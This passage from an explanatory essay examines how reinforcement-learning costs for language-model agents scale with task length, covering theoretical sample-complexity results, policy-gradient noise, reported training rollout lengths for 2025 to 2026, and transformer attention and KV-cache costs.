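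Persistence may be unusually easy to teach with one grade per episode. A trainer needs many attempts to find out which of a thousand edits fixed a bug, because the useful edits differ from task to task. But almost every successful attempt at a long task involves carrying on after setbacks, so giving equal credit to every action reinforces that habit. Goedecke himself suspects that models learned not to give up by training on longer and longer attempts. If so, the early lessons from long episodes needed relatively few attempts.

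Once a model no longer gives up and knows its tools well, it has little to gain from improving further at either, and later lessons may be harder to learn. This explanation therefore fits a rapid improvement in 2025 better than a trend that continues for years. It also does not explain why the models could make good use of the extra time.

Goedecke is not certain that there is anything to explain, because progress could have slowed without anyone noticing. People easily notice the mistakes of a model less capable than they are, but they struggle to judge how far a more capable model exceeds them. METR's measurements partly answer this doubt, since they do not rely on impressions.

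### Whether more RL can pay for itself

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* forecast, has debated the benefits of RL directly with Ord. They agree that much of the benefit comes from letting a model use much longer reasoning productively. Ord counts this as a cost, because the developer pays for RL once but someone has to pay for the longer reasoning at every use. This cost rises with every query, so the developer can't spread it over more sales. If each query costs 100 times as much, people have to be willing to pay 100 times as much for it, and Ord doubts that they will. He thinks developers will be able to use ten times as much computation per query only when the cost per token has fallen about tenfold.

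Kokotajlo replied that customers will pay more, because longer and more complex tasks are worth more to them. He expects the next thousandfold increase in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last, mostly because it will let models do useful work over even longer runs.

The test is whether agents stay cheaper than people as tasks lengthen, as Kokotajlo expects. In the example from *MirrorCode*, the agent was much cheaper. Rebuilding the bioinformatics toolkit cost $251, which is about $3 for each hour an engineer would have spent, even if the engineer had needed only two 40-hour weeks. Costs could rise a good deal before hiring the engineer made more sense, at least on tasks specified this precisely.

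Even if Kokotajlo is right about the benefits, the next thousandfold increase will take longer than the last, because developers can no longer get it by moving computation from other uses. He accepts that this will cause some slowdown. His argument implies that the trend can continue as fast as developers can add computation and make it cheaper.

Past increases in RL did not produce sudden leaps either. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that he had thought time horizons might reach 8 hours by then if developers greatly scaled up RL. Developers did scale it up, but time horizons grew only somewhat faster than before, doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with every 185 days in 2024.

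In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist linked the acceleration more closely to RL in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, with roughly steady progress before and after. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the effect of large-scale RL arriving a year later than at OpenAI, which would not require AI systems to have sped up the research.

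This reading makes further acceleration less likely than Cotra's does, but it also fits poorly with the slowdown argument. If RL caused OpenAI's faster pace, and long episodes were making RL rapidly less productive, the pace should have dropped again as RL grew to a large share of the company's computation, but this index showed no visible drop.

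## Does learning need more episodes as tasks lengthen?

Longer episodes cost more to run, but the cost of training also depends on how many episodes the model needs. If a task becomes ten times as long and the model needs the same number of episodes, training costs about ten times as much. If it also needs ten times as many episodes, training costs about a hundred times as much. If every extra step doubled the number of episodes, training on even a fifty-step task would be infeasible.

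Reinforcement learning theory contains proofs of all three outcomes. The proofs are consistent with one another because they rest on different assumptions about the environment and how the agent explores it.

### A problem small enough for a table

Theorists usually start with an environment that has S states (situations the agent can be in) and A actions. Each episode lasts H steps. At each step the agent sees its state, picks an action, collects any reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent does not know these probabilities at first. Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode, so a single pass-or-fail grade at the end is a special case. Theorists then ask how many episodes an algorithm needs to produce, with high probability, a policy whose average total reward is within ε of the best possible.

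If H is 1, the algorithm needs about SA/ε² episodes. It has to try each action in each state about 1/ε² times, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. A robot that can move in 4 directions from each of 10 rooms has 40 combinations to try, so with ε = 0.1 it needs around 4,000 episodes, ignoring constant factors.

With a larger H, the robot has to plan ahead, and small errors in its estimates can add up over many moves. But a longer episode also gives it more observations, and there are still only 40 combinations to learn about.

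### Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture

By 2018, the best proofs implied that the number of episodes needed hardly depended on H, although most researchers considered long horizons very hard. In *Open Problem*, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty. Many proofs capped each step's reward at 1/H, which rules out one large reward at the end. They conjectured that without this cap, any algorithm would need at least about SAH/ε² episodes.

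Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020, and *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) explains how. The method uses a finite list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for any possible environment, and evaluates every policy on the list with the same episodes. The number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A longer horizon H requires a longer list, of roughly (H/ε)^(SA) policies, but the logarithm of that number is only about SA × log(H/ε). The full bound on the number of episodes grows with the cube of log H, so lengthening the horizon 10,000-fold, from 100 steps to a million, multiplies the bound by 27.

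Checking every policy on such a list takes exponential time. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient algorithm that also needs far fewer episodes. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and adds a bonus to the estimated value of the combinations it has tried least. The agent then follows the plan with the highest estimated value, bonuses included. Either the plan works well, or the agent learns about an unfamiliar part of the environment. When ε is below 1/S, the algorithm needs as many episodes as the one-step problem does, up to logarithmic factors.

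Later work removed the dependence on H completely, at a price. Li and his co-authors' bound grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, brought this down to a polynomial, though a steep one. The last column below applies each formula to the robot with 10 rooms, without constants or logarithms:

| Result | Episodes | Growth with H | Robot example |
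| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step problem | SA/ε² | none | 4,000 |
| Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture | SAH/ε² | proportional | 4,000 × H |
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | logarithmic | 26 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | logarithmic | 8,000 |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | none | about 10²¹, if the exponent is S |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | S⁹A³/ε² | none | 6.4 trillion |

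The algorithm from 2020 has much the best guarantee at any realistic horizon, even though its bound still contains log H.

### Why this does not rescue language-model training

These bounds count episodes, but the cost of training depends on the total number of steps. Li and colleagues count an episode that the agent abandons early as a full one, and note that any algorithm needs a number of observations at least proportional to the horizon H. If the robot needs 8,000 episodes whatever their length, it takes 80 million steps with episodes of 10,000 steps and 8 billion with episodes of a million. So even with the best possible result, the cost grows in proportion to the horizon.

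The bounds also assume a small number of states. A language model's state is everything in its context, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ different histories ten tokens long. S therefore grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and every bound in the table grows with S. The agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it learns nothing from counting its visits. A neural network partly avoids these problems by treating similar histories alike. The number of episodes it needs then depends on how many situations differ in ways that affect the right action, and nobody knows how to count those for a software project.

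Another assumption is that the environment follows the same rules at every step. If the rules can change from step to step, the table has S × A × H entries, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the extra dependence on H is then unavoidable. It adds a factor of √H to their measure, the total reward lost during learning, which means a factor of H in the number of episodes. A long project in which each stage brings unfamiliar problems is closer to this case than to the robot walking around the same ten rooms.

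### The combination lock

The algorithms behind these bounds also explore deliberately, which language-model training mostly does not do. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a standard example, the combination lock, to show how much deliberate exploration matters. The agent starts at one end of a chain, and the only reward is at the other end. It has two actions. The good one moves it one place toward the reward, and the bad one ruins the attempt.

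If only one of two actions is correct at each step, an agent that picks actions at random completes a task of H steps with probability 2^−H, which is about one in a million for 20 steps and one in 10³⁰ for 100 steps. With A actions per step, it needs about A^H attempts to succeed once. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests an exploration algorithm on a combination-lock task with 10 actions and 100 steps, where a random attempt succeeds with probability 10^−100.

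Learning from failures does not help if they all look the same. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes an agent that usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally tries a random one. All its ratings start at zero and every failed attempt earns zero, so the ratings stay at zero until it first succeeds. If the task is to open a lock whose combination takes half the episode to enter, the agent needs about A^(H/2) episodes, where A is the number of actions available at each step and H is the number of steps in an episode.

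An agent that keeps a map can open the lock quickly. It goes back to the furthest place it has reached and tries an action it has not tried there. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) compares methods with and without this kind of planned exploration on a similar chain of length N. Those without it need about 2^N episodes, while those with it need a number proportional to N.

GRPO has no such map. It explores only by sampling from the current policy, and on a long enough lock every group of attempts would be silent. Running more attempts would hardly help, because the true gradient is itself almost zero, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows for a chain of this kind. To see why, suppose the policy takes the good action with probability p_i at step i. Its chance of success is

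J = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_H

and the benefit of improving one step is the product of all the other probabilities. With 100 steps and every p_i at ½, that is 2^−99. Getting one step right is worthless while the agent gets the others wrong.

Pretraining greatly raises the chance of success, because a pretrained model does not act at random. If it gets each of 100 steps right with probability 99%, it opens the lock 37% of the time, and about 97% of groups of eight attempts provide a learning signal. With 1,000 steps, it succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts, but cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% brings success back to 37%. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but each tenfold reduction in the error rate lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

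Most real tasks are also more forgiving than a lock. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, a forum comment, points out that a longer version of a task can be easier because it leaves time to correct mistakes. A chess grandmaster may lose a very fast game they would have won at a slower pace. An agent that breaks a program can run the tests, see what failed and undo the change, so its chance of success need not be a product of H probabilities. The comment also suggests that recordings of an expert could remove most of the exploration problem, since a chain is easy to follow once an expert has demonstrated it.

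### Noise in the policy gradient

Even when a model often succeeds, the training algorithm has to determine which of its actions helped. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) calculates how much harder this becomes when the algorithm gives each action credit for rewards further into the future.

The horizon h is set through a discount γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). A reward k steps after an action counts towards that action's credit with weight γ^k. If h is 1, γ is 0 and each action gets credit only for its own reward. If h is 256, γ is about 0.992 and rewards hundreds of steps later still count.

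The calculation assumes independent timesteps, meaning that an action affects its own reward and nothing that happens afterwards. It then runs as follows:

1. The credit for the action at time t is r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, minus a critic's prediction of that sum.
2. Every reward after r_t is noise, because the action had no influence on it. The critic learns to subtract the average of this noise but cannot predict the rest.
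3. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the noise has variance Var(r) × (γ² + γ⁴ + …), which equals Var(r) × γ²/(1 − γ²).
4. Since γ = (h − 1)/(h + 1), the fraction γ²/(1 − γ²) equals (h − 1)²/4h, or ¼(h + 1/h − 2).
5. The policy gradient multiplies the credit by ∇ log π. The noise has nothing to do with the action, so it simply adds to the variance that the gradient would have had anyway.

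The variance of the gradient is therefore approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the part that would remain with perfect credit assignment and Π measures the effect of the noise. Both are matrices, because the gradient has a component for every weight in the network, and neither depends on h. The bracket is 0 when h is 1, about 14 when h is 16, and about 254 when h is 256.

A trainer can cancel out extra variance by averaging over proportionally more data. So the data needed to reach a given level of performance should be roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, h. When h is large, this approaches the direct proportion that Cotra had assumed.

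Hilton and colleagues tested the prediction on a task where the assumption of independence holds exactly. At each step the model saw a random handwritten digit and received a reward of 1 for labelling it correctly. A wrong label had no effect on the next digit. They tried horizons from 1 to 256 with networks of many sizes, and counted how many digits each network had to label before it reached 99% accuracy. The counts closely followed a straight line as the horizon grew. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons, and at the shortest horizons the count fell slightly as the horizon grew, which they attributed to poorly tuned settings.

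The artificial task isolates one effect but leaves out most of what makes long tasks difficult. The model never has to discover a rare sequence of actions, and no mistake causes problems later. In a software project, one bad early decision can spoil all the work that follows. The later rewards are then correlated, and the variance of a sum of h such rewards can grow with h² instead of h. A good critic removes only the part of this variance that it could have predicted before the action.

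Some indirect evidence suggests that the horizon also matters in richer environments. When computation was used most efficiently, a network learning the video game Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as one of the same size learning the digits with h = 1. Hilton and his co-authors consider longer horizons a plausible explanation, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

### From steps to episodes

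The digit experiment measured training in single steps. If an episode lasts h steps and learning takes a + bh steps, then learning takes b + a/h episodes, which does not grow with h. So the result is consistent with needing a constant number of longer episodes.

Whether that holds for an agent with one grade per episode depends on what the agent has to learn from the grade. In GRPO, when half the attempts succeed, every advantage is +1 or −1, so each attempt contributes plus or minus the sum of ∇ log π over its H actions. Each term in that sum averages zero given what came before, so the terms are uncorrelated even if the timesteps are not independent, and the average squared length of the sum is proportional to H. The noise in one attempt therefore grows as √H, and whether learning needs more episodes depends on whether the useful part of the update grows as fast.

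Learning does not need more episodes if the agent uses the same skill at every step. In the forum comment's example, an agent plays 1,000 games of tic-tac-toe in a row before it receives its total score. The commenter guesses that this would not be much harder to learn than a single game. Relative to the usual spread in total scores, each game matters about 1/√1,000 as much as it would alone. But the agent can learn the same thing from all 1,000 games, so together they contribute √1,000 times as much as one game played alone. The noise grows by the same factor, so the agent needs about the same number of episodes. The comment is right about episodes, but the agent has to play about 1,000 times as many games.

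If success depends on a few decisions and the rest make no difference, the useful part of the learning signal stays the same as the task length H increases, while the noise grows with √H. Averaging over K episodes reduces the noise by a factor of √K, so the agent needs a number of episodes proportional to H.

| What determines success | Episodes needed | Total steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One skill, used independently at every step | about constant | proportional to H |
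| A few decisions among many irrelevant ones | proportional to H | proportional to H² |
| An exact sequence that the agent must find by chance | proportional to A^H | proportional to H × A^H |

### Would a grade for every step help?

Grading each action separately (process rewards) may not make learning much easier than giving one grade to the whole trajectory (outcome rewards). In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared the two for learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They proved that, with suitable data, outcome rewards are no harder to learn from than process rewards, apart from factors that are polynomial in H.

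The proof uses a simple method that fits a reward to every combination of state and action, so that the fitted rewards along each recorded trajectory add up to the trajectory's actual total reward. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses the fitted rewards as if they were real rewards given at each step.

When many trajectories pass through the same state, matching their total rewards forces the fitted rewards to be nearly right both before and after that state. On a single trajectory, a reward fitted too high at one step could cancel one fitted too low at another. But the trajectories arrive and leave by different routes, and what happens after the state does not depend on the route in. If the errors on the way in varied from route to route, the totals could not be right for every combination of routes in and out.

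This works only if the recorded trajectories cover the situations that a better policy would meet. Jia and his co-authors measure coverage by a number C, the largest ratio between how often the better policy takes an action in a state and how often the recorded policy did. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions at random, the better policy always takes the same one, and the choice does not affect the next state. Then C is 2, whereas comparing whole trajectories over H steps would give a ratio of 2^H. The theorem's bound depends on C rather than the trajectory ratio, and guarantees an error of at most ε with about H³C/ε² trajectories, up to a factor for the range of reward functions considered.

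For language models, this advantage disappears because each state contains the full text so far. The last state therefore contains the whole trajectory, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C essentially becomes the ratio for whole trajectories. The theorem still gives similar guarantees for outcome and process rewards, but both can become exponentially weak. Even where C stays small, a bound that is polynomial in H can require many trajectories. With a factor of H³, the guarantee for a task ten times as long requires 1,000 times as many. This is an upper limit, and better methods may need fewer.

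An agent that gathers its own data has a harder problem because it must find good trajectories before it can learn from them. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this case. The number of episodes it needs also grows with H³, multiplied by a measure of how varied the environment is. The agent follows its current plan for the first h steps and then switches to a fixed policy, repeating this for every h from 1 to H, so one round of exploration takes H episodes. The algorithm has to estimate rewards and plan at the same time. If it fixed a reward estimate first and then planned around it, it could keep collecting episodes that never correct the estimate.

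Chen and colleagues also found problems where outcome rewards are exponentially worse. In one, each episode has two steps, and the agent knows how the environment behaves but not the reward function, which depends on d unknown numbers. Existing algorithms need about d²/ε² episodes when they receive a reward at each step, but any algorithm that receives only the total needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d. The total reward can therefore provide very little information even in a short task, depending on how the parts of the reward combine.

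A trainer that can restart an episode from the middle has another way to turn outcomes into grades for each step. It runs several attempts from just before and just after an action, and uses the change in the average result as the action's reward. This estimates the action's advantage under whichever policy finishes the attempts. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that any policy can be used to finish them. The total advantage of the policy being trained differs from its true performance only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. Using the average result after the action, without subtracting the average before it, can lead to a worse policy. How well these grades work in practice depends on how much compute it takes to estimate them and how accurate the estimates are.

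### What each side has to assume

If longer tasks only made each attempt longer, the cost of training would grow in proportion to task length. Someone who expects the cost to become prohibitive must also assume that longer tasks contain more distinct lessons, a few important decisions among many others, or sequences that the model will rarely find by sampling. They must also assume that only the final grade distinguishes the important decisions from the rest.

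The optimistic view assumes that long tasks consist mostly of familiar situations, and that models start out good enough to succeed fairly often and recover from their mistakes. Even if these assumptions hold, the theory gives no reason to expect the total amount of training needed to grow more slowly than task length.

Training can fail even when a model could reuse what it learns at one step in all the others. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a small model's training collapsed although the longer versions of its task needed no new skills.

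Different assumptions probably hold for different tasks. An agent that updates 1,000 files in the same way gets 1,000 chances per episode to practise one skill. If a research project's success depends on the question the agent chooses in the first hour, the agent makes that choice only once per episode, and the grade also reflects everything it did afterwards.

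## How long training rollouts have been, 2024 to 2026

In early 2025, a long training rollout was a maths solution of tens of thousands of tokens. By the second half of 2026, the longest publicly reported rollouts were coding runs that lasted several hours and used roughly a million tokens. Most of these reports come from laboratories that release their models' weights. The companies with the most capable models rarely publish how long their training rollouts are.

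Developers report three different lengths, and people often confuse them. The first is the cap, the maximum length the training system allows for an attempt. The second is the average length of attempts during training. The third is the length of a run in an evaluation or product demonstration, which may not match any length in training.

### Reasoning models

In 2022 and 2023, developers mostly used reinforcement learning to fit models to human preferences. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts typical responses in this training at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, began training with responses of about that length, and they grew to an average of about 9,000 tokens during training.

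Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts R1's longest chains of reasoning at 32,000 tokens. He also reports average lengths on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, of about 12,000 tokens for the first version of R1 and about 23,000 for the May 2025 update. Zhang uses the 23,000 figure to illustrate how long training trajectories are, but it comes from an evaluation of the updated model.

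Token limits for this kind of training have risen since, though not enormously. The *DAPO* recipe allowed about 20,000 tokens in 2025. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's October 2026 report, gives a limit of 131,072 tokens for a specialist model trained mostly on science questions, about four times the length of R1's longest chains.

### Search and coding agents

An agent's trajectory also contains everything its tools return, so it can fill a context window quickly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* (2025), which describes a web research agent, reports that an agent without memory management can fill its context window within 10 turns. Moonshot let its agent discard documents it no longer needed, which extended single training rollouts to more than 50 turns. In an early comparison, a model trained this way used 30% more turns and performed better than one trained without memory management.

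From then on, a rollout could be longer than the context window. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against equating window size with rollout length, because an agent that keeps summarising its history can do a long task in a short window. A large window is also poor evidence of long rollouts. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a million-token window built to hold entire agent trajectories, but that figure is the window's capacity, not the length of any rollout.

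Estimates of a typical agent rollout's length vary widely. Zhang's survey puts it at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens, and cites one software engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *WAR* (2026), a paper on training systems, says software engineering trajectories often reach tens of thousands of tokens.

Some of the spread probably comes from how people count. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history in every turn. After 64 turns the history is 128,000 tokens long. But the model reads the whole history again at each turn, and counting every reading gives

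2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 64) ≈ 4.2 million tokens

Both numbers are legitimate descriptions of the same attempt, and they differ by a factor of more than 30.

### The longest rollouts on record

Alibaba has published the most detailed account of very long rollouts. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models to build whole software repositories from written descriptions. Each update used 512 attempts (16 at each of 32 tasks), the same number as Together AI used for its much earlier coding agent. With the 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average, so the 16 attempts at a task took about 31 hours of agent time in total. The slowest of the 16 took 2.96 hours on average, and GRPO-style training cannot score any attempt until all 16 have finished.

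The larger Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, was slower. On 61% of tasks, its slowest attempt took at least four hours. The time limit cut off many of those attempts, so the reported durations are shorter than they would have been without it.

Wang and his co-authors trained Qwen 3.8 with "700K tokens per rollout", which could mean a cap or an average. If it is an average, each update used about 358 million tokens and all 48 updates used about 17 billion. The run took 75 hours and raised the model's score on a repository-building benchmark from 52.5% to 58.5%.

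The paper also describes this class of task as using around a million tokens per attempt, counting repeated context every time the model reads it. But if an attempt has 300 model calls, that averages only about 3,300 tokens per call, which is very little for an agent whose history regularly fills its context window. The million probably leaves out at least some of the repeated context.

Moonshot reached a similar scale. *Kimi K3* (2026), its July report on a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, describes "million-token agentic RL". According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, rollout lengths varied widely, and the system paused unfinished attempts and resumed them in the next iteration. So a million tokens was the limit, and many attempts must have been much shorter. Moonshot also trained K3 to write less by giving each problem a token budget, with a reward of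 −1 for exceeding it. It lowered the budget in steps to produce versions of the model with shorter reasoning.

Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes (isolated computers for the agent to work in) to train and evaluate K3, so the number of training rollouts can't be worked out from that total. The context lengths published for K3 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, are from evaluation rather than training. K3 scored 91.2 in the standard run, where the agent summarised its history whenever the history passed 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when it could use the full million tokens instead.

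### How far averages fall below the cap

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports both caps on attempt length and average lengths, which are far lower. The team trained separate copies of a 375-billion-parameter model on different kinds of task and then merged them. The copy trained on office work had a cap of 128,000 tokens, but its average attempt grew from 27,100 to 35,900. The copy trained to use business software and similar tools had the same cap and finished with an average of 18,300.

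The search agent came much closer to its limit. Its attempts reached an average of 62,000 tokens under a cap of 96,000, and the longest attempt at every training step hit the cap. The share of attempts cut off rose from 14% to 22%, and the agent's score stopped improving after the first 20 updates. When an attempt is cut off, the team still counts its reward in the group's average but does not train on its tokens, so the model learns least from the longest attempts.

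The search agent wrote only about 10,000 of its 62,000 tokens, and almost all the rest came from its tools. R1 was writing about as many tokens per maths problem by the end of its training. Measured by tokens written, the agent's attempts were hardly longer than R1's, although the agent had to decide what to do next many times.

The number of turns per attempt can fall while the number of tokens rises. The office-work agent went from 20 turns per attempt to 14 but used more tokens per attempt, because it learned to do more in each turn.

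The table collects the figures. Averages are from the end of training, and a dash means only that there is no figure to enter.

| Model and task | Date | Token cap | Average tokens | Turns | Attempts per task | Time per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | January 2025 | 32,000 (longest chains) | about 9,000 | 1 | – | – |
| *DAPO*, maths | 2025 | about 20,000 | – | 1 | – | – |
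| Kimi-Researcher, web research | 2025 | – | – | over 50 in long attempts | – | – |
| NVIDIA's SWE-RL, coding | undated | 196,608 | – | up to 200 | – | up to 1 hour |
| *Kimi K3*, agent tasks | July 2026 | about 1 million | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6, building repositories | September 2026 | – | – | hundreds | 16 | 1.93 hours on average |
| Qwen 3.8, building repositories | September 2026 | 700,000 (or average) | – | hundreds | 16 | slowest of 16 often over 4 hours |
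| Nemotron 3.5, science | October 2026 | 131,072 | – | 1 | 16 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5, terminal, coding and search | October 2026 | – | – | – | 16 | up to 2 hours |
| *K2-Horizon*, search | November 2026 | 96,000 | 62,000 | – | 32 | – |
| *K2-Horizon*, office work | November 2026 | 128,000 | 35,900 | 14 | 32 | – |
| *K2-Horizon*, tool use | November 2026 | 128,000 | 18,300 | 19 | 128 | – |
| *K2-Horizon*, reasoning | November 2026 | 64,000 | – | 1 | 16 | – |

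Group sizes show no simple trend. The largest, 128, was used for the shortest of the agent rollouts, where extra attempts require little compute. But NVIDIA and Alibaba both kept 16 attempts per task even when each could take two hours or more, so developers have not yet had to give up comparing attempts at the same task as rollouts have grown longer.

### What closed laboratories disclose

As Ord notes, the leading companies do not usually publish the length of their training episodes. OpenAI has said what kinds of task it trained Deep Research on, but that does not show how long the attempts were.

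The token budgets that outside evaluators allow are sometimes used as a substitute for the length of training rollouts. Ord's guess of a million output tokens per attempt for o3 started from METR's budget of about 16 million tokens per task, which included both input and output.

The guess may be several times too high. If METR's count includes every re-reading of the history, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn would use 16 million tokens after about 180 turns. Its history would be only about 180,000 tokens long, and part of that would be tool output. METR also chose the budget as a limit on how far it would let o3 run, and OpenAI could have trained the model on attempts of a quite different length.

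Long demonstrations, such as the 14-hour and 19-day runs in *MirrorCode*, also don't show that Anthropic or anyone else trained a model on attempts of that length.

### Rollouts and time horizons compared

If time horizons had grown much faster than rollouts, that would suggest that models can do longer tasks than the ones they trained on. Whether they have done so depends on which rollout figure one uses:

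| Measure | Early 2025 | Second half of 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest rollouts | 32,000 tokens (DeepSeek-R1) | about 1 million (Kimi K3) | 31 times | 3.6 months |
| Longest reasoning responses | 32,000 tokens (DeepSeek-R1) | 131,072 (Nemotron 3.5) | 4 times | 10 months |
| Average rollouts | about 9,000 tokens (DeepSeek-R1) | 18,000 to 62,000 (K2-Horizon's agents) | 2 to 7 times | 8 to 22 months |
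| METR's 50% time horizon | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | about a working week | 40 times | 4 months |

The longest rollouts grew about as fast as time horizons. K2-Horizon's averages grew far more slowly, but its team had a smaller model than Moonshot or Alibaba and chose shorter caps. The paper that gives 700,000 tokens for Qwen 3.8 is ambiguous about whether that figure is an average. If it is, average rollouts grew 78-fold between January 2025 and September 2026, which is faster than time horizons.

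All of these comparisons are also between tokens and human working time. If Qwen 3.6 worked 6 to 50 times faster than a person, as Claude Opus 4.7 roughly did on the bioinformatics toolkit in *MirrorCode*, its average training attempt of 1.93 hours would equal 12 to 97 hours of human work, a range that includes a working week. This estimate is crude because the ratio comes from one task and a different model, but it shows that rollouts of a few hours could already be as long as the longest tasks on METR's trend.

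A more basic problem is that the two sets of figures describe different companies' models. The time horizons are for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the long rollouts are from Moonshot and Alibaba. *Kimi K3* reports that its model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic trains on attempts that last for days or gets longer time horizons from short attempts and better methods. Chen, Wang and Qu also point out that the same model completes longer tasks when the software around it is better, so time horizons can lengthen without any change in training.

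Comparing training and evaluation for a single model avoids some of these difficulties. The K2-Horizon team trained the model on attempts of at most 128,000 tokens, then tested it on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, with a window of 512,000 tokens and up to 100 steps. It scored 65.3, the best of the five open-weight models compared. The model may have used far fewer than 512,000 tokens, so the score does not establish that it worked beyond its training length. On BrowseComp, the team had the agent clear its history at 95,000 tokens, which kept each stretch of work within its training length.

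K2-Horizon also learned from other models' long attempts. After the reinforcement learning, the team trained it on 330 billion tokens of further examples, mostly attempts recorded from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The 32-billion-parameter version had no reinforcement learning stage and still scored 62.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step work at a command line, compared with 70.2 for K2-Horizon. A model whose own training rollouts were all short may therefore have learned to do long tasks by imitating a model that ran long ones.

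## How computation and memory grow along a trajectory

Counting tokens understates the computation and memory a long rollout needs, because later tokens need more of both than earlier ones. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to process the whole history each time they produce a token. Attention takes more computation and memory as the history grows.

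### Why the millionth token costs more than the first

Take a dense transformer, one that uses all its weights for every token. It has N parameters, L layers and width d, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Generating one token takes two kinds of work:

- The model multiplies by its weights. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations, wherever the token comes in the trajectory.
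- In each layer, attention compares the new token with each of the n earlier ones (2dn operations) and takes a weighted average of the information stored about them (another 2dn). Over all the layers this comes to 4Ldn.

A token at position n therefore costs about 2N + 4Ldn operations. Adding this up from the first token to the last gives, for a trajectory of T tokens,

2NT + 2LdT²

The two kinds of work take the same amount of compute at n = N/(2Ld). In a standard design N is about 12Ld², which puts the crossover at 6d, or about 49,000 tokens when d is 8,192. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gets 8d, about 64,000 tokens, because its model has an extra weight matrix in each layer. Smaller models are narrower, so they reach the crossover at a smaller n.

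With 60 layers and a width of 8,192, the model has about 48 billion parameters, and its millionth token costs about 21 times as much as its first:

| Trajectory length | Operations | Share spent on attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.1 × 10^15 | 9% |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.9 × 10^16 | 50% |
| 1 million tokens | 1.1 × 10^18 | 91% |

Going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the computation by 18, and going from 100,000 to a million multiplies it by 55.

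### The key-value cache

Attention uses a key and a value for each earlier token. The model matches the key against the new token, and the value holds the information to pass on. Neither changes once computed, so the system stores them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess its entire history for every new token.

Attention runs in several parallel "heads", and many models let groups of heads share keys and values to save space. If the 60-layer model has 8 sets of keys and values per layer, each with 128 numbers of 2 bytes, one token takes up

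2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes

or about 0.25 MB. The first 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. A million tokens take about 246 GB, and NVIDIA's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory in total.

The chip also has to read the whole cache to generate each new token. At the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second, reading 246 GB would take about 51 milliseconds. Rollouts that run together can share one reading of the model's weights, but each has its own history to read. NVIDIA explains that arithmetic limits how fast a chip can process a long new prompt (prefill), while memory bandwidth limits how fast it can generate. Memory bandwidth also limits how fast it can process a short new message after a long cached history, which is what most of an agent's turns involve.

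### Fewer rollouts on each chip

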